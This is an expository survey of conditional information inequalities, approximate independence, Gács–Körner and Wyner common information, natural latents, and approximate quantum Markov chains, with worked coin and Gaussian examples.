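The entropies in this family grow with q, so a bound that also depends on the total entropy could still hold. Kaced and Romashchenko rule out such a bound too. They keep q fixed, say at 1,009, and draw the four objects N times independently, which multiplies every entropy by N. They then replace the list of points A with a compressed version A′, which contains just enough information to reconstruct A for someone who has the list of points B. The Slepian–Wolf theorem on data compression guarantees that such a version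 exists and is almost independent of B. Because A′ is a function of A, it also remains independent of B given C. They then divide all entropies by N and let N grow.

In the limit, I(A′;B) and I(A′;B|C) are both exactly zero. The compression has lowered the entropies that involve A by at most 0.0099 bit per draw, so I(C;D|A′) is at most 0.02 bit, I(C;D|B) is still zero and I(C;D) is still 0.999 bit. The Zhang–Yeung inequality therefore fails by about 0.98 bit even though its premises hold exactly. The entropy vectors of actual distributions come arbitrarily close to this limit, though none equals it. With a total entropy of about 50 bits, the premises' errors can therefore be arbitrarily small while the conclusion fails by nearly a bit, provided the alphabets are allowed to grow.

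The related inequality, in which A and B determine C, also fails for such limits. In their longer paper, Kaced and Romashchenko show that other essentially conditional inequalities do hold for these limits. Ingleton's inequality holds for them if I(A;C|D) = I(A;D|C) = 0, and also if I(B;C|D) = I(C;D|B) = 0. Each result follows from an infinite sequence of unconditional inequalities, and an unconditional inequality that holds for all entropy vectors also holds for their limits.

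### An independence implication that does not relax

An essentially conditional inequality yields a statement purely about independence if one adds premises that make its right-hand side zero. Kenig and Suciu do this with the second of the surviving results. Suppose that

- C and D are independent given A, and also given B,
- A and B are independent, and
- B and C are independent given D.

Then C and D are independent. The proof uses an inequality of Matúš, which holds for every distribution and every positive whole number k:

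I(C;D) ≤ I(C;D|A) + I(C;D|B) + I(A;B) + ((k+1)/2)·[I(B;C|D) + I(C;D|B)] + (1/k)·I(B;D|C).

If all the premises hold exactly, only the last term is left, and a large enough k makes it arbitrarily small. If they hold only approximately, a large k also multiplies their errors. Let s be the sum of these errors. A k near √(2·I(B;D|C)/s) balances the two effects and bounds I(C;D) by roughly √(2s·I(B;D|C)). For coins, I(B;D|C) is at most 1 bit, so the conclusion's error is at most on the order of √s.

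A coin example from Kaced and Romashchenko shows that this order is right. Let B be a fair coin, and let A be independent of B and equal to 1 with probability 2ε. If A = 0, set C = 0 and D = B. If A = 1, set D = 0 and let C be the opposite of B. The first three premises hold exactly, because A and B are independent and fixing the value of either one makes C or D constant. The fourth premise fails slightly, with I(B;C|D) about 2.9ε² bit, while the conclusion fails with I(C;D) about ε bit. For ε = 0.01, the premises' total error is 0.00029 bit and the conclusion's is 0.0098 bit. Matúš's inequality with k = 83 gives an upper bound of 0.024 bit on the conclusion's error.

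Kenig and Suciu illustrate the geometry with a cone in three dimensions, the set of all (x, y, z) with x and z non-negative and y² ≤ xz. If x = 0 then y = 0, yet no λ gives y ≤ λx throughout the cone, because its curved surface meets the plane x = 0 tangentially. However, y ≤ x/ε + εz/4 holds for every ε > 0, so making the coefficient of z small makes the coefficient of x large.

For implications that hold in the limit, Kenig and Suciu give a general bound of the same form, λ times the premises' errors plus a small fraction of the total entropy. In Matúš's inequality, the fraction is 1/k and λ is (k+3)/2. The Zhang–Yeung inequality cannot have even this kind of bound, because its violation at the limit point above is 0.98 bit, and the bound would require it to be smaller than every positive fraction of 50 bits.

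### Which independences make Ingleton's inequality hold

The list of such cases is complete for four variables. In 2021, Milan Studený described ten minimal sets of independence assumptions that each make Ingleton's inequality hold, and left three candidates for an eleventh undecided. Boege (2022) eliminated all three in *No eleventh conditional Ingleton inequality*, using a single distribution on four binary variables. This distribution satisfies four independences, including all those in the candidate sets, and violates Ingleton's inequality by about 0.011 bit. Boege located the region of violations by numerical optimisation, then searched it for a distribution with rational probabilities so that exact integer arithmetic could confirm the result.

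Five of the ten sets contain a single independence, and these cause no trouble. The identity

I(C;D|A) + I(C;D|B) + I(A;B) − I(C;D) = I(C;D|B) + I(A;C|D) + I(A;B) − I(A;C)

shows, for example, that Ingleton's inequality can fail by at most I(A;C). If A and C are nearly independent, it nearly holds, with constant 1. Similar identities cover the other four single assumptions, which are that C and D are independent, that A and C are independent given B or given B and D, and that A and B are independent given C and D.

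The other five sets contain two independences each, and all five are essentially conditional. Apart from swapping A with B or C with D, they are:

- A and B are independent, and also independent given C. This is the Zhang–Yeung case, which fails for limits of entropy vectors.
- Given C, B is independent of A and of D. Whether this case survives in the limit is open.
- A and C are independent given D, and A and D given C. This case survives.
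- A and C are independent given D, and C and D given A. This case survives.
- Given D, C is independent of A and of B. Whether this case survives is open.

Studený also showed that these ten results, together with Shannon's inequalities, yield every valid implication between conditional independences of four discrete variables. Deriving any such implication that has no linear approximate version must therefore use at least one of the five pairs.

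The lack of a linear version can be a mild defect. To prove that the last pair in the list has no linear version, Boege uses a family in which the premises' errors shrink like ε and the violation of the conclusion shrinks like ε·log(1/ε). When ε is one millionth, the violation is only about five times the premises' total error.

### Turning mutual information into a variable

Matveev and Romashchenko (2026), in *Structural Properties of Entropic Vectors and Stability of the Ingleton Inequality*, bound how far Ingleton's inequality can fail in the two surviving cases when their conditions hold only approximately. If I(A;C|D) and I(A;D|C) are each at most ε·I(C;D), the inequality fails by at most a constant times √ε·I(C;D). If instead I(A;C|D) and I(C;D|A) are each at most ε·I(A;D), it fails by at most a constant times √ε·I(A;D). When the first condition holds for both A and B, the bound improves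 to the order of ε·log(1/ε)·I(C;D).

The proofs start from an exact lemma. If A is independent of C given D, and of D given C, then some variable W can be computed from C alone and also from D alone, and A is independent of the pair (C, D) given W. W may not account for all the mutual information between C and D, but the remainder, I(C;D|W), stays the same when we also condition on A. It therefore contributes equally to I(C;D) and I(C;D|A), and the argument for extractable information proves the inequality.

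With approximate premises, such a W has to be built, and Matveev and Romashchenko do this in steps:

1. Draw k fresh copies of A, each from the distribution of A given C and D, independently of one another.
2. Replace the bundle of copies by a variable W that is a function of C and D together and gives the same information about them. A technique due to Ahlswede and Körner from the 1970s makes this possible for long blocks of independent draws, with entropies counted per draw.
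3. Bound the cost. Each copy adds at most I(A;D|C) to H(W|C), the part of W that C alone leaves undetermined, and at most I(A;C|D) to H(W|D). After k copies, both are at most kε·I(C;D).
4. Find a good place to stop. Adding one more copy to the bundle changes I(C;D|W) exactly as learning A itself would. This quantity starts at I(C;D) and cannot become negative, so at least one of the first k steps lowers it by no more than I(C;D)/k. At that step A reveals almost nothing about C and D beyond what W already does.

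Increasing the number of copies, k, reduces the error in the last step but increases the penalty. The two balance when k is about 1/√ε, which produces the square root. The resulting bounds on Ingleton's inequality apply to single draws, although constructing W requires long blocks.

If B satisfies the same conditions as A, far fewer copies suffice, because the proof can then treat A and B symmetrically. If every step cuts I(C;D|W) at least in half, about log₂(1/ε) copies reduce it to ε·I(C;D), which is negligible. If some step does not, Ingleton's inequality follows at that point with an error no larger than the error accumulated so far.

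Coin examples show that no rate better than √ε is possible for the pair I(A;C|D) and I(C;D|A). For the pair I(A;C|D) and I(A;D|C), the known examples do not rule out an improvement to ε^(2/3). Nobody knows whether the logarithm in the third bound is necessary. If it is, finitely many polynomial inequalities cannot describe the entropy vectors of four variables.

*Revisiting the Stability of the Ingleton Inequality* (Csirmaz, 2026) gives shorter proofs with explicit constants. If I(A;C|D) + I(A;D|C) is at most I(C;D)/k² for a whole number k above 1, the inequality fails by at most (3/k)·I(C;D). For example, if the sum is at most one ten-thousandth of I(C;D), the violation is at most 3% of I(C;D). If the corresponding sums for A and for B are both at most I(C;D)/2ᵏ, the violation is at most (3k/2ᵏ)·I(C;D). At k = 20, where each sum is at most about one millionth of I(C;D), the bound is 0.006%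 of I(C;D), compared with 0.3% from the condition on A alone.

These percentages are relative to the information that C and D share, so the guarantee weakens in absolute terms as that amount grows. If C and D share one bit, errors in the premises totalling 0.0001 bit allow a violation of 0.03 bit. If they share 1,000 bits, errors totalling 0.1 bit allow a violation of 30 bits.

Both papers also prove a result about two further variables, E and F, which can be arbitrary. When A and B both nearly satisfy the premises, the sum of Ingleton's inequalities for the pair A, B and for the pair E, F holds up to an error of order √ε·I(C;D). So if the inequality fails by a large margin for E and F, it must hold by a large margin for A and B. Csirmaz derives this from a new infinite family of unconditional inequalities, whose existence Matveev and Romashchenko had left open. A smaller error, of order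 ε·log(1/ε), would follow from another family, which Csirmaz has checked numerically for k up to 9 but not proved.

### Consequences for work with data

The first coin family shows how an exact theorem can mislead an analyst. With 5,000 samples and ε = 0.01, a standard likelihood-ratio test at the 5% level misses the dependence between A and B about nine times in ten. The other three premises hold exactly, so the data will usually appear to satisfy all four, and the analyst would conclude from the Zhang–Yeung inequality that C and D are independent. Testing C and D directly would almost always show that they are not. The practical damage is small, however, because treating C and D as independent changes no event's probability by more than half a percentage point.

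Large violations require large alphabets and a relation as contrived as that between the line and the parabola. In 2012 Kaced and Romashchenko knew of no practical use of the fragile inequalities, though they warned that such a use could mislead. They added that proofs in secret sharing often rely on conditional inequalities, but in all the applications they knew of, these follow directly from unconditional ones, so the results keep a linear bound when their conditions hold only approximately.

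An analyst can often check which situation applies. Csirmaz notes that automated provers easily handle Shannon-type inequalities for up to 14 variables. If a prover finds multipliers for the premises, the implication has a linear version with those multipliers. If it finds none, Matveev and Romashchenko suggest adding their variable W to the problem, with its three approximate properties as extra constraints, and running the solver again. A proof found this way is valid up to an error of order √ε. When both attempts fail for four variables, the list of ten assumptions identifies the pair of independences responsible. For five or more variables no such list exists, and a failed search does not settle whether the implication has an approximate version.

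## What two variables share when there is noise

The Ingleton inequality can fail because two variables may have mutual information without any data in common. This is normal for measurements. Two thermometers in one room agree closely, but no digit on the first is certain to match a digit on the second. The intersection rule, which failed for three nearly identical coins, has no approximate version for the same reason.

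### Two reliable witnesses

Under the intersection rule, if X is independent of Y given Z, and of Z given Y, then X is independent of the pair (Y, Z). Positive probabilities are the simplest and best-known condition that guarantees the rule, according to *On the Intersection and Composition properties of conditional independence* (2025).

Let X be a fair coin toss, and let two witnesses report it as Y and Z, each mistaken with probability 0.01, independently of the other. All eight combinations have positive probability. Given Z, only 0.081 bit of uncertainty about X remains, so Y can add at most that much, and it in fact adds 0.060 bit. The same is true with Y and Z exchanged, so both premises nearly hold. But Y alone gives 0.919 bit about X, and the two reports together give 0.979 bit. The conditional mutual information is small here because each report adds little to the other, but it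 would also be small if the reports carried no information about X.

Applying the chain rule a few times shows where the missing information is:

I(X;Y,Z) = I(X;Y|Z) + I(X;Z|Y) + I(Y;Z) − I(Y;Z|X).

This holds for any three variables. In the example, the two premises together contribute 0.119 bit, I(Y;Z) contributes the other 0.860 bit, and the last term is zero. Since the last term is never negative, the conclusion's error is at most the sum of the premises' errors plus I(Y;Z). The intersection rule therefore holds approximately, with constant 1, when Y and Z are nearly independent.

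*Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata* (Doubrovinski, 2026) gives this bound for the case where X is a function of Y and Z, and extends it to any number of variables. Claude Opus 5.5, an AI model, formulated and proved the inequality at Doubrovinski's request. The term I(Y;Z) cannot be left out, as the example of three identical coins shows.

### Blocks in a probability table

Positive probabilities rescue the exact rule because they rule out a certain pattern of zeros. The documentation of the software package dit, in dit's *Gács-Körner Common Information*, introduces the pattern with a game. One player sees Y and another sees Z. Without communicating, both must write down the same symbol every time, and they want that symbol to have as much entropy as possible. Suppose the joint probabilities are these:

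| | Z = 0 | Z = 1 | Z = 2 | Z = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y = 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| Y = 1 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| Y = 2 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Y = 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |

The table splits into three blocks with no rows or columns in common, and each player can tell from their own value which block the pair is in. A player who sees a 0 can't tell whether the other sees a 0 or a 1, so the players can't always agree on anything finer than the block. The block is therefore the common part of Y and Z. Its entropy is the Gács–Körner common information K(Y;Z), which Péter Gács and János Körner defined in 1973. Here the blocks have probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, so K is 1.5 bits.

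The blocks of any table are the connected pieces of a graph. The graph has a dot for every possible value of Y and of Z, and a line joins two dots if their values can occur together. If every entry of the table is positive, the graph is in one piece, so the common part is constant and K is zero.

The double Markov theorem, an exercise in Csiszár and Körner's textbook, uses the common part to describe every exact failure of the intersection rule. If X is independent of Y given Z, and of Z given Y, then X is independent of the pair given the common part of Y and Z. To prove this, suppose the values y and z can occur together. The distribution of X given both is its distribution given z alone, by the first premise, and its distribution given y alone, by the second. The distribution of X is therefore the same at both ends of every line in the graph, and hence throughout each connected piece.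 The intersection rule is the special case with a single piece. For continuous variables with a density, *On the Intersection Property of Conditional Independence* (Peters, 2014) gives detailed conditions for the rule, which depend on whether paths connect the region of possible values.

X may depend on only some of the information in the common part. For example, if X is a coin flip whose bias depends only on whether the pair in the table above is in the largest block, a label that merges the other two blocks is enough. Hayashi and Zhao (2026), in *Sufficient Algebras for Conditional Double Markovity*, point out that the conditional distribution of X can always serve as the label, and that it may be coarser than the full common part.

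The theorem is useful for proving that a Gaussian distribution is optimal for some inequality, because such proofs often end by having to derive full independence from two conditional independences. Hayashi and Zhao (2026) proved a version for three-part quantum states in *Double Markovity for quantum systems*, so that such proofs could be used for quantum systems. In their version, separate measurements on two of the parts yield the common label. When a fourth system belongs to both sides, a label still exists in the classical case but may not in the quantum case. In a four-qubit example from their later paper, both premises hold exactly, yet one bit of conditional mutual information remains whatever label one records alongside the original state.

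### What one per cent of noise destroys

Now let Y be a fair coin toss and Z a copy of it that is wrong with probability 0.01. The errors lower K from 1 bit to 0, as they did for the copies that disagreed once in a million tosses, but the mutual information between Y and Z is still 0.919 bit.

*Common Information, Noise Stability, and Their Extensions* (Yu and Tan, 2022) describes a random process that helps explain the drop. The process starts with a value of Y, draws a value of Z given that Y, then draws a new Y given that Z, and repeats. The common part is whatever this process can never change. With 1% errors, the process switches between 0 and 1 about once in a hundred draws. It usually keeps the same value for many draws, but the definition depends only on whether the value can ever change.

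Longer records do not help extract shared randomness. Suppose two people each hold one version of a million such tosses, and each computes a string from their own version without communicating. Gács and Körner proved that if the strings agree almost certainly, their entropy per toss is at most K, up to an amount that vanishes for long records. *A short proof of the Gács–Körner theorem* (2023) accordingly defines common information as the rate at which one can extract the same randomness from both variables, and that rate is zero here.

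The two people cannot agree on even one fair bit more reliably than by each copying their first toss, which works 99% of the time. Hans Witsenhausen showed this in 1975 using the maximal correlation, which is the largest correlation between any function of Y and any function of Z. For this pair it is 0.98, regardless of the number of tosses. Two fair bits that agree with probability p have a correlation of 2p − 1, so p cannot exceed 0.99. *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (Karakasis and Saad, 2026) explains that, under mild conditions, a non-constant common part exists exactly when the maximal correlation is 1. Two Gaussian variables with correlation ρ have a maximal correlation of |ρ|, so they have no common part unless one determines the other, even though their mutual information can be arbitrarily large.

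The double Markov theorem therefore has no approximate version that keeps the exact common part. In the example of the witnesses, both premises hold to within 0.060 bit and the common part is constant, yet X depends on the pair by 0.979 bit. An approximate common part works better. Matveev and Romashchenko began their work on Ingleton's inequality from an exact lemma about extracting a variable W, which is the double Markov theorem in different notation. Their construction gives a W that each of the two variables nearly determines, but it has a square-root loss and requires long blocks of draws. Doubrovinski leaves open whether some suitable measure of common information can replace I(Y;Z) in the approximate intersection rule, in a related setting that uses individual strings and shortest programs instead of probabilities.

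### Wyner's common information

Aaron Wyner proposed a different measure in 1975. He looked for a variable W that explains the whole dependence between Y and Z, without requiring that anyone can compute W from either. Wyner's common information is the least information such a variable can carry about the pair:

C(Y;Z) = min I(W;Y,Z), over all W that make Y and Z conditionally independent.

For the noisy coin, the best W is a fair coin toss of which Y and Z are both slightly faulty copies. If Y and Z differ with probability a, each copy must be wrong with probability

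b = ½(1 − √(1 − 2a)),

because two copies differ when exactly one of them is wrong, which has probability 2b(1 − b) = a. With h for the entropy of a biased coin, as before, the pair has entropy 1 + h(a), of which 2h(b) remains for someone who knows W. Hence

C = 1 + h(a) − 2h(b).

For a = 0.01, b is about 0.00503 and C is 0.990 bit. In bits, the three measures compare as follows:

| Probability that Y and Z differ | Gács–Körner | Mutual information | Wyner |
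|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.919 | 0.990 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.531 | 0.873 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Wyner's measure, C, also applies to a communication problem in which a sender knows long sequences of both Y and Z, one receiver needs Y, and another needs Z. The sender has a common channel that reaches both receivers and a private channel to each. To keep total traffic at its minimum of H(Y,Z) bits per toss, the sender must put at least C of those bits on the common channel. For the noisy coin, the total is 1.081 bits per toss, with 0.990 on the common channel and 0.046 on each private one.

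The order K ≤ I ≤ C in the table holds for any Y and Z. It follows from the identity for the intersection rule, with W in place of X. If W is the common part, Y and Z each determine it, so the first two terms on the right vanish and the entropy of W is I(Y;Z) − I(Y;Z|W), which is at most I(Y;Z). If instead Y and Z are independent given W, the last term vanishes, and the information W carries about the pair is at least I(Y;Z). The three measures are equal only if Y and Z are independent within every block, as in the table of the game, where all three are 1.5 bits.

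Small errors in the data change Wyner's measure only slightly. *An Elementary Completeness Proof for Secure Two-Party Computation Primitives* (2014) proves that Wyner's measure is a uniformly continuous function of the joint distribution, whereas the Gács–Körner measure is discontinuous. But Wyner's measure, C, is harder to calculate than the Gács–Körner measure, K. Finding K takes little more than tracing the connected pieces of a graph, while *Wyner's Common Information and the Common Entropy are NP-Hard to Compute* (2026) shows that no efficient method exists for C in general, assuming, as is standard, that P and NP differ.

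Karakasis and Saad note that as variables are added, K can only fall and C can only rise. Suppose there are three people and three coins, and each pair of people sees a different coin that the third person does not. Both measures are 1 bit for any two of the people. For all three together, K is 0, because no coin is visible to everyone, and C is 3 bits, because explaining all the dependences takes all three coins.

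### The price of a natural latent

A natural latent over Y and Z is a variable W that satisfies mediation and redundancy. Exact mediation is Wyner's requirement that Y and Z be independent given W. Exact redundancy means that W is independent of Y given Z and of Z given Y, which are the premises of the double Markov theorem. Rearranging the identity relates the errors of the two conditions:

I(W;Y|Z) + I(W;Z|Y) = I(W;Y,Z) − I(Y;Z) + I(Y;Z|W).

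The left side is the total redundancy error and the last term is the mediation error. If mediation is exact, the two redundancy errors add up to at least C − I. If redundancy is exact, W depends on the pair only through the common part, so the mediation error is at least I − K. An exact natural latent therefore exists only when K, I and C are equal. When every combination of values has positive probability, this happens only if Y and Z are independent, in which case a constant is an exact natural latent. For the coin with 1% errors, exact redundancy leaves all 0.919 bit of the dependence unexplained. Exact mediation leaves much smaller errors, since Wyner's W mediates exactly and each of its two redundancy errors is 0.035 bit.

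In June and July 2026, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong applied these classical results to natural latents. *Introduction*, the first post, explains that the series concentrates on Gaussian variables because every quantity in the theory then has an explicit formula. For two Gaussian variables with correlation ρ between 0 and 1, no latent that carries any information about them satisfies redundancy exactly, since they have no common part. Wyner's common information exceeds the mutual information by log₂(1 + ρ), so an exact mediator has a redundancy error of at least ½ log₂(1 + ρ) for at least one of the two variables.

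As ρ approaches 1, this minimum rises towards half a bit, even though the two variables become almost identical. To see why, let W be the true temperature, and let each thermometer have a small error of its own. A second, equally accurate reading halves the variance of the estimate from the first. Halving the variance of a Gaussian variable reduces its entropy by half a bit, whether the error is a degree or a thousandth of a degree.

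Allowing some mediation error lowers the price. *On Wyner's Common Information in the Gaussian Case* (2019) had solved the relaxed form of Wyner's problem, in which Y and Z may still share up to ε bits given W. Let r = √(1 − 2^(−2ε)), which is the correlation of two Gaussian variables that share ε bits. The least information W can then carry is

½ log₂ [(1 + ρ)(1 − r) / ((1 − ρ)(1 + r))].

Substituting this into the identity gives the exact trade-off. With a mediation error of ε, the larger of the two redundancy errors is at least

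½ log₂ [(1 + ρ)/(1 + r)],

and a Gaussian latent that treats Y and Z alike achieves it.

When ρ = 0.8, the variables share 0.737 bit, and exact mediation requires a redundancy error of 0.424 bit on each side. Allowing a mediation error of 0.05 bit reduces the required redundancy error to 0.258 bit. The two errors are equal at 0.159 bit, so every latent over this pair has at least one error that large. In general, they are equal at ½ log₂ [(1 + ρ)²/(1 + 2ρ)], which approaches 0.208 bit as ρ approaches 1.

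If each side observes several features, the mediation error has to be divided among them. According to *Introduction*, the best latent reduces all strongly correlated features to the same leftover correlation and leaves out any feature whose correlation is already below that level. For two features with correlations of 0.9 and 0.2, the latent carries information about both as long as the allowed mediation error is below 0.059 bit. Above that, it carries none about the weaker one. The post predicts that concepts shared between observers lose their components one at a time instead of blurring gradually.

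The post concedes that the world is not even approximately Gaussian, and the half-bit minimum does depend on that assumption. For the noisy coin, the redundancy error of Wyner's latent falls from 0.035 bit at 1% errors to 0.00001 bit at one error in a million. This agrees with the compactness argument, by which errors must vanish with the noise when the alphabet is fixed. Two Gaussian variables avoid the argument because more precise measurements reveal ever more digits, and the last few digits always remain in doubt. Half a bit also matters less when the variables share more. At ρ = 0.99, Wyner's latent carries 3.8 bits about the pair, all but 0.5 of which one variable alone supplies. The identity, by contrast, holds for every distribution, and so does the minimum of C − I for the total redundancy error of an exact mediator. (Whether a deterministic latent can always do nearly as well as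 a noisy one is a separate question.)

### Relaxing and learning the common part

A direct way to make the common part tolerate noise is to let the two sides disagree a little. Karakasis and Saad describe a version by Salman Salamatian and colleagues that maximises the entropy of a function f(Y) subject to H(f(Y)|Z) ≤ δ. For the coin with 1% errors, the answer is 0 bits when δ is below 0.081 and 1 bit when it is above. The answer still jumps, but the user's choice of δ now sets the noise level at which it does.

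*Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems* (2026) relaxes the idea for people's estimates. A classical theorem of Robert Aumann implies that two people with the same prior who know each other's estimate of a quantity must have the same estimate. If each can predict the other's only with a mean squared error of ε, the mean squared difference between their estimates is at most 2√(ε·Var), where Var is the variance of the quantity. The estimates therefore still nearly agree when ε is small, but the bound is again worse than linear in ε. For an event with prior probability one half and ε = 0.0001, the typical (root-mean-square) difference between their probabilities is at most 0.1.

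For images and other data with many dimensions, the probability table is too large to write down. *Gács-Körner Common Information Variational Autoencoder* (Kleinman, Achille and colleagues, 2022) therefore trains neural networks to find the common part. The common variable z can be random, but it must have the same distribution given either view, so p(z|x₁) = p(z|x₂) for every pair of views that can occur together. The training looks for the variable that has the most information about the views while meeting this condition.

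If this condition holds exactly, noise is as destructive as before. The distribution of z must be the same along every line of the graph, so z can depend on the views only through the common part, by the argument that proves the double Markov theorem. Training, however, enforces the condition only through a penalty on the KL divergence between the two distributions, and a small mismatch adds little to the loss. Each view has its own encoder, which produces a common code and a private code, and a decoder reconstructs the images from them. The loss penalizes information in the private code a hundred times as heavily as information in the common code, so the networks use the private code only for what the views do not share.

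One test used pairs of computer-generated images of a coloured object in a room. The images in each pair had the same object shape, size and viewing angle, but the colours of the floor, wall and object varied independently. The common code contained at least 1.98 of the 2 bits about shape, 2.73 of the 3 bits about size and 3.83 of the 3.91 bits about angle, and no measurable information about the colours. The private codes contained 3.31 of the 3.32 bits about each colour. Another test used pairs of handwritten digits of the same class, each rotated independently. The method kept both the class and the rotation, while a standard contrastive method, which learns only what two views have in common, lost the rotation.

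In the computer-generated images, the shared factors were exactly equal and the images had no noise, so an exact common part existed. That test shows that networks can find blocks in a table far too large to write down, but not how well the penalty works when noise has joined the blocks.

Later work has turned to data compression that allows small errors. *Mutual Information Bounds for Lossy Common Information* (2025) extends the order K ≤ I ≤ C to imperfect reconstructions by showing that the mutual information between the two reconstructions lies between the corresponding versions of the Gács–Körner and Wyner measures. *Lossy Common Information in a Learnable Gray-Wyner Network* (de Andrade, Harell and Bajic, 2026) presents a neural codec for pairs of computer-vision tasks that use the same image. The codec follows Wyner's communication scheme, with one common and two private channels.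 Across six vision benchmarks, it transmitted much less redundancy than separate codecs for the two tasks and consistently performed better.

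## Quantum Markov chains with no exact chain nearby

For random variables, the conditional mutual information I(A;C|B) equals the KL divergence to the nearest Markov chain, so every approximate chain has an exact one close by. Quantum Markov chains are likewise the states with zero conditional mutual information, but a quantum state can have arbitrarily little of it and still be far from every exact chain. This matters in physics because approximate quantum Markov chains arise naturally as thermal states of matter whose particles interact only locally, as Salzmann, Bergh and Datta (2024) point out in *Robustness of Fixed Points of Quantum Channels*.

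### States as matrices

A quantum system of dimension d has at most d states that one measurement can tell apart with certainty. A qubit has dimension 2. The density matrix, a d × d matrix usually written ρ, contains everything one can predict about the system. Its eigenvalues are non-negative and add up to 1. If its off-diagonal entries are all zero, the diagonal is an ordinary probability distribution. Two states of a qubit show what the other entries do:

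| | Row 1 | Row 2 |
|---|---|---|
| ρ₁ | ½, 0 | 0, ½ |
| ρ₂ | ½, ½ | ½, ½ |

In both states, a measurement that distinguishes 0 from 1 gives each result half the time. In ρ₁ the same is true of every measurement that distinguishes two states, but in ρ₂ one such measurement always gives the same result.

The von Neumann entropy H of a state is the ordinary entropy of its eigenvalues. It is 1 bit for ρ₁ and 0 for ρ₂, whose eigenvalues are 1 and 0. A state with zero entropy is called pure, and a vector can represent it. The trace distance between two states is half the sum of the absolute eigenvalues of their difference. Like total variation distance, it equals the largest difference between the probabilities the two states give to the same measurement outcome.

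Two systems A and B together have a density matrix whose rows and columns correspond to pairs of values. The partial trace over B gives the state of A alone by adding up entries with equal values of B, as one does for a marginal distribution:

ρ_A(a,a′) = Σ_b ρ(ab,a′b).

Two qubits in the pure state (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2, an equal superposition of "both 0" and "both 1", have joint entropy 0, but each qubit alone is in the state ρ₁, which has 1 bit of entropy. The pair therefore has less entropy than either qubit alone, which cannot happen with random variables. A state of two systems is separable if it is a probabilistic mixture of states in which the two are independent. Otherwise it is entangled, as this one is.

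### Conditioning on something that has no value

Conditioning on a classical random variable B means fixing a value b and looking at the distribution of the other variables given that value. A quantum system B has no value until it is measured. Different measurements give incompatible sets of values, and measuring generally disturbs the state. The quantum definition of I(A;C|B) therefore keeps only the classical four-entropy formula, with von Neumann entropies in place of Shannon entropies.

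The formula no longer averages over the values of B. *Static classical-quantum-entanglement trade-offs* (2026) notes the same contrast for conditional entropy, which is a nonnegative average when the conditioning system is classical but can be negative when it is quantum. For the two entangled qubits, H(AB) − H(B) is −1 bit.

It is thus not obvious that quantum conditional information cannot be negative too. Elliott Lieb and Mary Beth Ruskai proved in 1973 that it cannot. Their theorem, strong subadditivity, is

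H(AB) + H(BC) ≥ H(ABC) + H(B).

It also means that A shares at least as much information with B and C together as with B alone. Decomposition, weak union and contraction follow from just the chain rule and non-negative conditional information, so they also hold for approximate independence in quantum systems, again with constant 1.

### What an exact quantum chain looks like

Hayden, Jozsa and colleagues (2003), in *Structure of states which satisfy strong subadditivity of quantum entropy with equality*, describe every state for which I(A;C|B) = 0. In such a state, B splits into blocks, and each block j consists of two separate subsystems, a left part Lⱼ and a right part Rⱼ. The whole state is

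ρ_ABC = ⊕ⱼ qⱼ ρ(A,Lⱼ) ⊗ ρ(Rⱼ,C).

The symbol ⊕ places the blocks along the diagonal of the matrix, with zeros elsewhere, and ⊗ joins independent systems. With probability qⱼ, B is in block j, where A is correlated only with the left part and C only with the right part.

If B is classical, each value of B is a block with trivial left and right parts, and the formula becomes P(b)P(a|b)P(c|b). At the other extreme, B can be a single block of two qubits, one maximally entangled with A and the other with C. Then AB and BC each have 1 bit of entropy, ABC has 0 and B has 2, so the conditional information is 1 + 1 − 0 − 2 = 0.

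The proof starts from a theorem of Dénes Petz, by which I(A;C|B) = 0 exactly when some operation on B alone can restore a lost C. Applying this operation and then discarding C leaves the state of A and B unchanged. Each result of a measurement on A leaves B in a particular state, and the combined operation must leave all these states unchanged. By a theorem of Koashi and Imoto, B must then have a block structure in which the states may differ in the block probabilities and the left parts, but the right part of each block is always the same. The theorem also implies that the operation cannot act on the left parts, so the restored C can be correlated only with the right parts.

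Within a block, A and C are independent. Ignoring B, their joint state is a mixture of product states, one for each block, so A and C are not entangled. It follows that if A and C are entangled, no choice of B makes the conditional mutual information zero. Conversely, every separable state of A and C becomes an exact chain if B records which term of the mixture is present.

### The cost of cutting B into blocks

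Ibinson and colleagues studied how far a quantum state is from the nearest exact chain. They measured the distance by the quantum relative entropy

D(ρ||σ) = Tr ρ(log₂ ρ − log₂ σ),

where Tr, the trace, is the sum of the diagonal entries. For diagonal matrices this is the KL divergence.

The classical proof replaces P(c|a,b) with P(c|b). The nearest quantum equivalent of the resulting distribution is the matrix exp(ln ρ_AB + ln ρ_BC − ln ρ_B). If all the eigenvalues of ρ are positive, the relative entropy from ρ to this matrix is still exactly I(A;C|B). But density matrices generally do not commute (the order of multiplication matters), so the matrix need not be a Markov chain or even have eigenvalues that add up to 1.

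To find the nearest exact chain, one instead has to choose a division of B into blocks and of each block into a left and a right part. For a given choice, the best chain results from two changes to ρ. A measurement first determines which block B is in, which removes all entries between different blocks. Then, within each block, one removes the correlation between A with the left part and C with the right part. The costs of the two changes add up:

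D(ρ||chain) = D(ρ||measured ρ) + Σⱼ qⱼ I(A,Lⱼ;Rⱼ,C).

When B is classical, one can read its exact value without disturbing anything, so the disturbance is zero and the correlation left to remove is I(A;C|B). When B is quantum, finer blocks leave less correlation to remove but cause more disturbance. Ibinson and colleagues prove that the sum of the two is never less than I(A;C|B), and they give examples in which it is much larger.

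Their first example has three qubits in the pure state

(|φ₊⟩|0⟩|φ₊⟩ + |φ₋⟩|1⟩|φ₋⟩)/√2, where |φ±⟩ = √(1 − x²)|0⟩ ± x|1⟩,

with the systems in the order A, B, C. For a pure state that stays the same when A and C trade places, the total cost is at least H(q) + 2Σⱼ qⱼH(Aⱼ), where H(q) is the entropy of the block probabilities and Aⱼ is A's state when B is in block j. Mixing states with probabilities qⱼ raises the average entropy by at most H(q), so this is at least H(A). For x = 0.01, the conditional information is 0.0002 bit and the distance to the nearest chain lies between 0.0015 and 0.0029 bit, at least seven times as much. For x = 10⁻⁶ it is at least 20 times as much. Both quantities go to zero, but no constant factor relates them.

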